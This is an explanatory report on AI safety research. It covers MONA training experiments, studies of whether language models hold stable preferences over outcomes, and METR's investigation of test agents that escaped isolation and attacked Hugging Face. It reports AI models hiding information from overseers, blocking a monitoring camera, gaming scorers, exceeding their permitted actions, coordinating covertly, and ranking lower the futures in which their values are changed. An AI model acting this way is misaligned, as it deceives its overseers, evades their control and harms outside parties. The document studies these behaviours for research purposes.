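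In the second setting, a model summarises a loan application and then uses only its summary to decide on the loan. The reward favours decisions that depend on a personal characteristic the model is not supposed to use. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide that information in the wording of the summary, where the overseer didn't notice it, and to use it when deciding. MONA removed the incentive to hide the information, because the reward for the summary didn't depend on the later decision.

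The third setting was a grid world, based on a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole. Its owners want only one box in the hole and use a camera to enforce this. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more than one, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. This setting is the closest of the three to the long plans that people worry about because it involves more than two steps, although its world is tiny.

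These results show that changing the grade can prevent certain harmful plans, even when the overseer couldn't have recognised the harm, but not what the trained systems value. A model that has learned to write thorough tests might care about good tests, about approval, or about nothing. It might also still have aims it picked up from human text or from earlier training on outcomes. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, because an action that immediately fools the overseer still earns approval.

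If the overseer can't see why a strange early move would help twenty steps later, MONA can't find that move, though ordinary training can. Developers will accept this limitation more readily when a harmful surprise would be intolerable than when a rival is training on results alone.

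## Measuring whether AI systems hold stable preferences about outcomes, 2023 to 2026

How developers trained a system, whether with MONA or with ordinary rewards, doesn't settle what the system cares about, so researchers have tried to infer this from its behaviour. They can learn little from a single success, because very different agents can produce it. Suppose three agents each warm a room to 20 degrees on an ordinary evening. One wants the room at 20 degrees, one runs the heater from six to eight out of habit, and one wants the room at 20 degrees but only if the tenant agrees.

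| What the agent is like | A window blows open at nine | The heater fails, but there is a spare | The tenant says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 20 degrees | Heats again | Fetches the spare | Heats anyway |
| Heats from six to eight | Does nothing | Does nothing | Heats from six to eight |
| Wants 20 degrees with consent | Heats again | Fetches the spare | Stops |

If an agent recovers after a disturbance and reaches the same temperature by another route, a preference for that temperature explains its behaviour better than a habit does. But an agent that also cares about getting consent would pass both tests. Testing whether the agent cares only about the temperature requires a situation where reaching it means breaking a rule about how to reach it. Failures are harder to interpret, since an agent that leaves a spare heater in the cupboard may want a warm room but not know how to plug the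 heater in.

### Asking models which of two worlds they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a ranking of outcomes in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, because a model may not always give the same answer.

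They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

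More capable models gave more decisive answers, had fewer cyclic preferences, and made choices that the fitted utilities predicted better. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its prizes, and more capable models came closer to meeting this requirement.

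Mazeika and colleagues ran another test that bears more directly on the dispute about outcomes, using 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. For example, the good ending might have a 70% probability from one start and 20% from the other. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that cares only about endings should value the two starts at 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities absurd, such as by having hard work make a promotion less likely. This is evidence that the models rank some situations by what they usually lead to.

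The list of outcomes the models ranked includes spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics and spending six hours helping an author edit a novel. These are activities, and a model might like them for their own sake. An agent that cares only about endings could rank such a list consistently, but so could one that also cares how it spends its time. A consistent ranking therefore isn't evidence that the models rank everything by how it ends.

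The narrow-outcome claim also requires preferences that stay the same over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, and found that more capable models came closer to discounting the future hyperbolically, as people do. They stress that such a model gives considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent's preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent divides a sum by 1 + 0.2n when the sum is n months away. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, because it values the later sum at only $917. It also prefers $1,100 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60, but after 60 months it will prefer the $1,000.

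The models' preferences give mixed support to the worry about human control. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, which is the attitude Bostrom expected of agents that protect their goals. But they also tended to rank outcomes lower the more coercive power they gave an AI. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model can dislike a change to its values, and say so, without resisting it.

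### What a forced choice can hide

Swapping the order of the options prevents a habit of picking "A" from looking like a preference, but makes it look like indifference. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, as does a model that can't rank the two outcomes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports some order bias in Llama 3.3 70B and little or none in GPT-4o.

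The same work suggests that a ranking may belong to the role a model is playing. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to play a student who wants the cheapest option, price alone predicted all its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or embedded the questions in software logs. These checks are good evidence that the answers don't depend on wording, but they don't show that the ranking would stay the same if the model's role changed.

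An agent can also rank outcomes consistently while the strengths of its preferences are inconsistent. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for judgments of this kind about a person's wishes and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so this doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*. But the narrow-outcome claim is about agents that make trade-offs, which depend on the strengths of preferences as well as their order.

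### From a ranking to a prediction

A ranking of outcomes is worth calling a goal only if it predicts what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a ranking predicts behaviour with what they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time, and the hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese.

1. For every level of success the mouse could have, take the behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
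2. Pick the level that best predicts the real mouse. Here it predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
3. Work out the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the figure for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. The first step allows clumsy agents to count as goal-directed too. No agent can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect.

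The measure can compare a preference about endings with a preference about the path. For an agent that always waits once and then heats twice in the three-step room, it gives 1 bit for agent A's utility function and 3 bits for agent B's, the same values as Yudkowsky's optimisation power. These equal 0.69 and 2.08 nats, the unit used for the mouse.

But Shah's construction, which assigns a utility of 1 to this history and 0 to all others, also scores 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues let the user choose in advance which utility functions to consider, or which features of the world the agent might care about, and the score depends on that choice. A good test would fit a utility function in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their algorithms only on small problems.

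Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of that kind on seven language models. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies, and fitted a utility function for each model on each subject. These functions predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the rankings were about as consistent as one would expect from *Utility Engineering*.

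The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked near the top and another for an outcome it had ranked near the bottom. Three other language models judged the two entries without being told which was which. If the rankings reflected the model's preferences, it should have put more effort into the entry for the outcome it had ranked highly.

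| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The result in the top row is consistent with chance, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to write better and the judges could see the difference. This is the best evidence against reading goals into forced choices. It also limits what one can conclude from another result in *Utility Engineering*, where the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, with their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time.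 That test shows agreement between two kinds of stated choice, neither of which requires any effort from the model.

The bottom row shows that a described consequence can affect how well models work, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. They may have cared about the harm or followed a learned rule against helping with such requests. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid. All four tasks were also short pieces of writing, and a model trained to finish long projects might let its preferences affect its work more than these models did.

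### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

*Utility Engineering* found that consistency rises with capability. In a 2023 blog post, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, had suggested the opposite "hot mess" theory, that the more intelligent an entity is, the less well a single goal describes its behaviour. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent by the second. These rankings are impressions, and people may find it harder to see what a more intelligent entity is aiming at.

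Sohl-Dickstein and others then measured incoherence directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Here is the same calculation for three heaters that should bring a room to 20 degrees, each tried on two evenings:

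| Temperatures reached | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 17 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 16 and 18 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 19 and 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The heater that reaches 19 and 21 is the best of the three, and it scatters no more than the one that reaches 16 and 18, yet its error is entirely incoherent. Incoherence can therefore rise either because a system has become more erratic or because its consistent errors have shrunk faster than its inconsistent ones.

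The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On every task where incoherence could be measured, it was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but much more of their error came from variance. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the variance, since losing track of a problem may also make a model take longer.

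Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

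They give two reasons to expect incoherence to last. Very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed objective, and small errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts is one effective correction. It reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, so the average of 32 had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single attempt. An agent acting in the world can't usually start again 32 times, but it can notice and correct an error, for example by checking the thermometer and turning the heater back on. Soares expected training on long projects to strengthen this kind of recovery.

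The split between bias and variance is weaker evidence about goals than those terms suggest. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has a large bias but need not have a goal. An agent with a fixed goal can also show high variance if researchers score its route rather than the outcome. For example, an agent whose goal is 20 degrees by midnight may reach that temperature every night while running the heater at different hours. Training can even aim to produce variance, as it did for the coin-collecting agents that learned to vary the length of their runs.

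Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But they believe their tasks had no important gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that it would account for most of the error as models improve and the other sources of error shrink towards zero. People who expect trouble from training on outcomes are worried about this case, which the experiments didn't include.

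### What the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were after

One observed case is the break-in that Yudkowsky cited as evidence of coherent agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

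Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and still sought a passing grade. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 of the agents gave for joining the attack. It labeled 97 as citing an interest in the program that would score them, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared resources or access, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could be counted under more than one reason. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts.

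The agents also had a false belief that helps distinguish between their possible goals. Early on, they worked out the answers to their tasks by a forbidden method. They thought the scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An agent that wanted only the answer would have had no reason to continue, and one that wanted to do the task as its users intended would have had no reason to fake a solution. A desire for the score better explains what the agents did over the next several days.

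A preference for passing their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked or ended their own runs to collect information that could help only the others. Often they had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would reject them whatever they did. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one of them reasoned before agreeing. But METR also found agents sharing discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and passing on their notes as their runs ended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). It could be a preference that other agents pass as well, or a habit of joining in when someone hands out work.

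One reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system was only trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. This would explain the behavior without a separate wish for power or for other agents' success. It fits most of the recorded reasons, but only if "the task" means getting a pass, since the agents knew their actions were outside what their users had asked for.

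A score is also a state of the world, because it is a number that a computer will hold after the agent has finished. Wanting it is therefore a preference over future states by Byrnes's test, even though the score is a tiny part of the future and gives the agent no obvious reason to keep the world in any particular condition afterwards. The agents tried several ways to get it and switched to others when one failed, as the temperature-seeking agent does when its heater breaks. But many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, and joined in the hope of finding something useful.

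Agents seldom followed rules about conduct when these conflicted with the score. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One agent, however, refused to take part. When another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, one of the others objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the idea was dropped. An agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to object unless it expected the email to backfire.

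Nobody varied the conditions to see which of these preferences caused the behaviour. A test could have told some agents that the scorer would accept the answers they already had, to see whether they stopped there. It could have given others a task they could solve honestly and a chance to help their peers by giving up their own pass, to see how much the peers mattered to them. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
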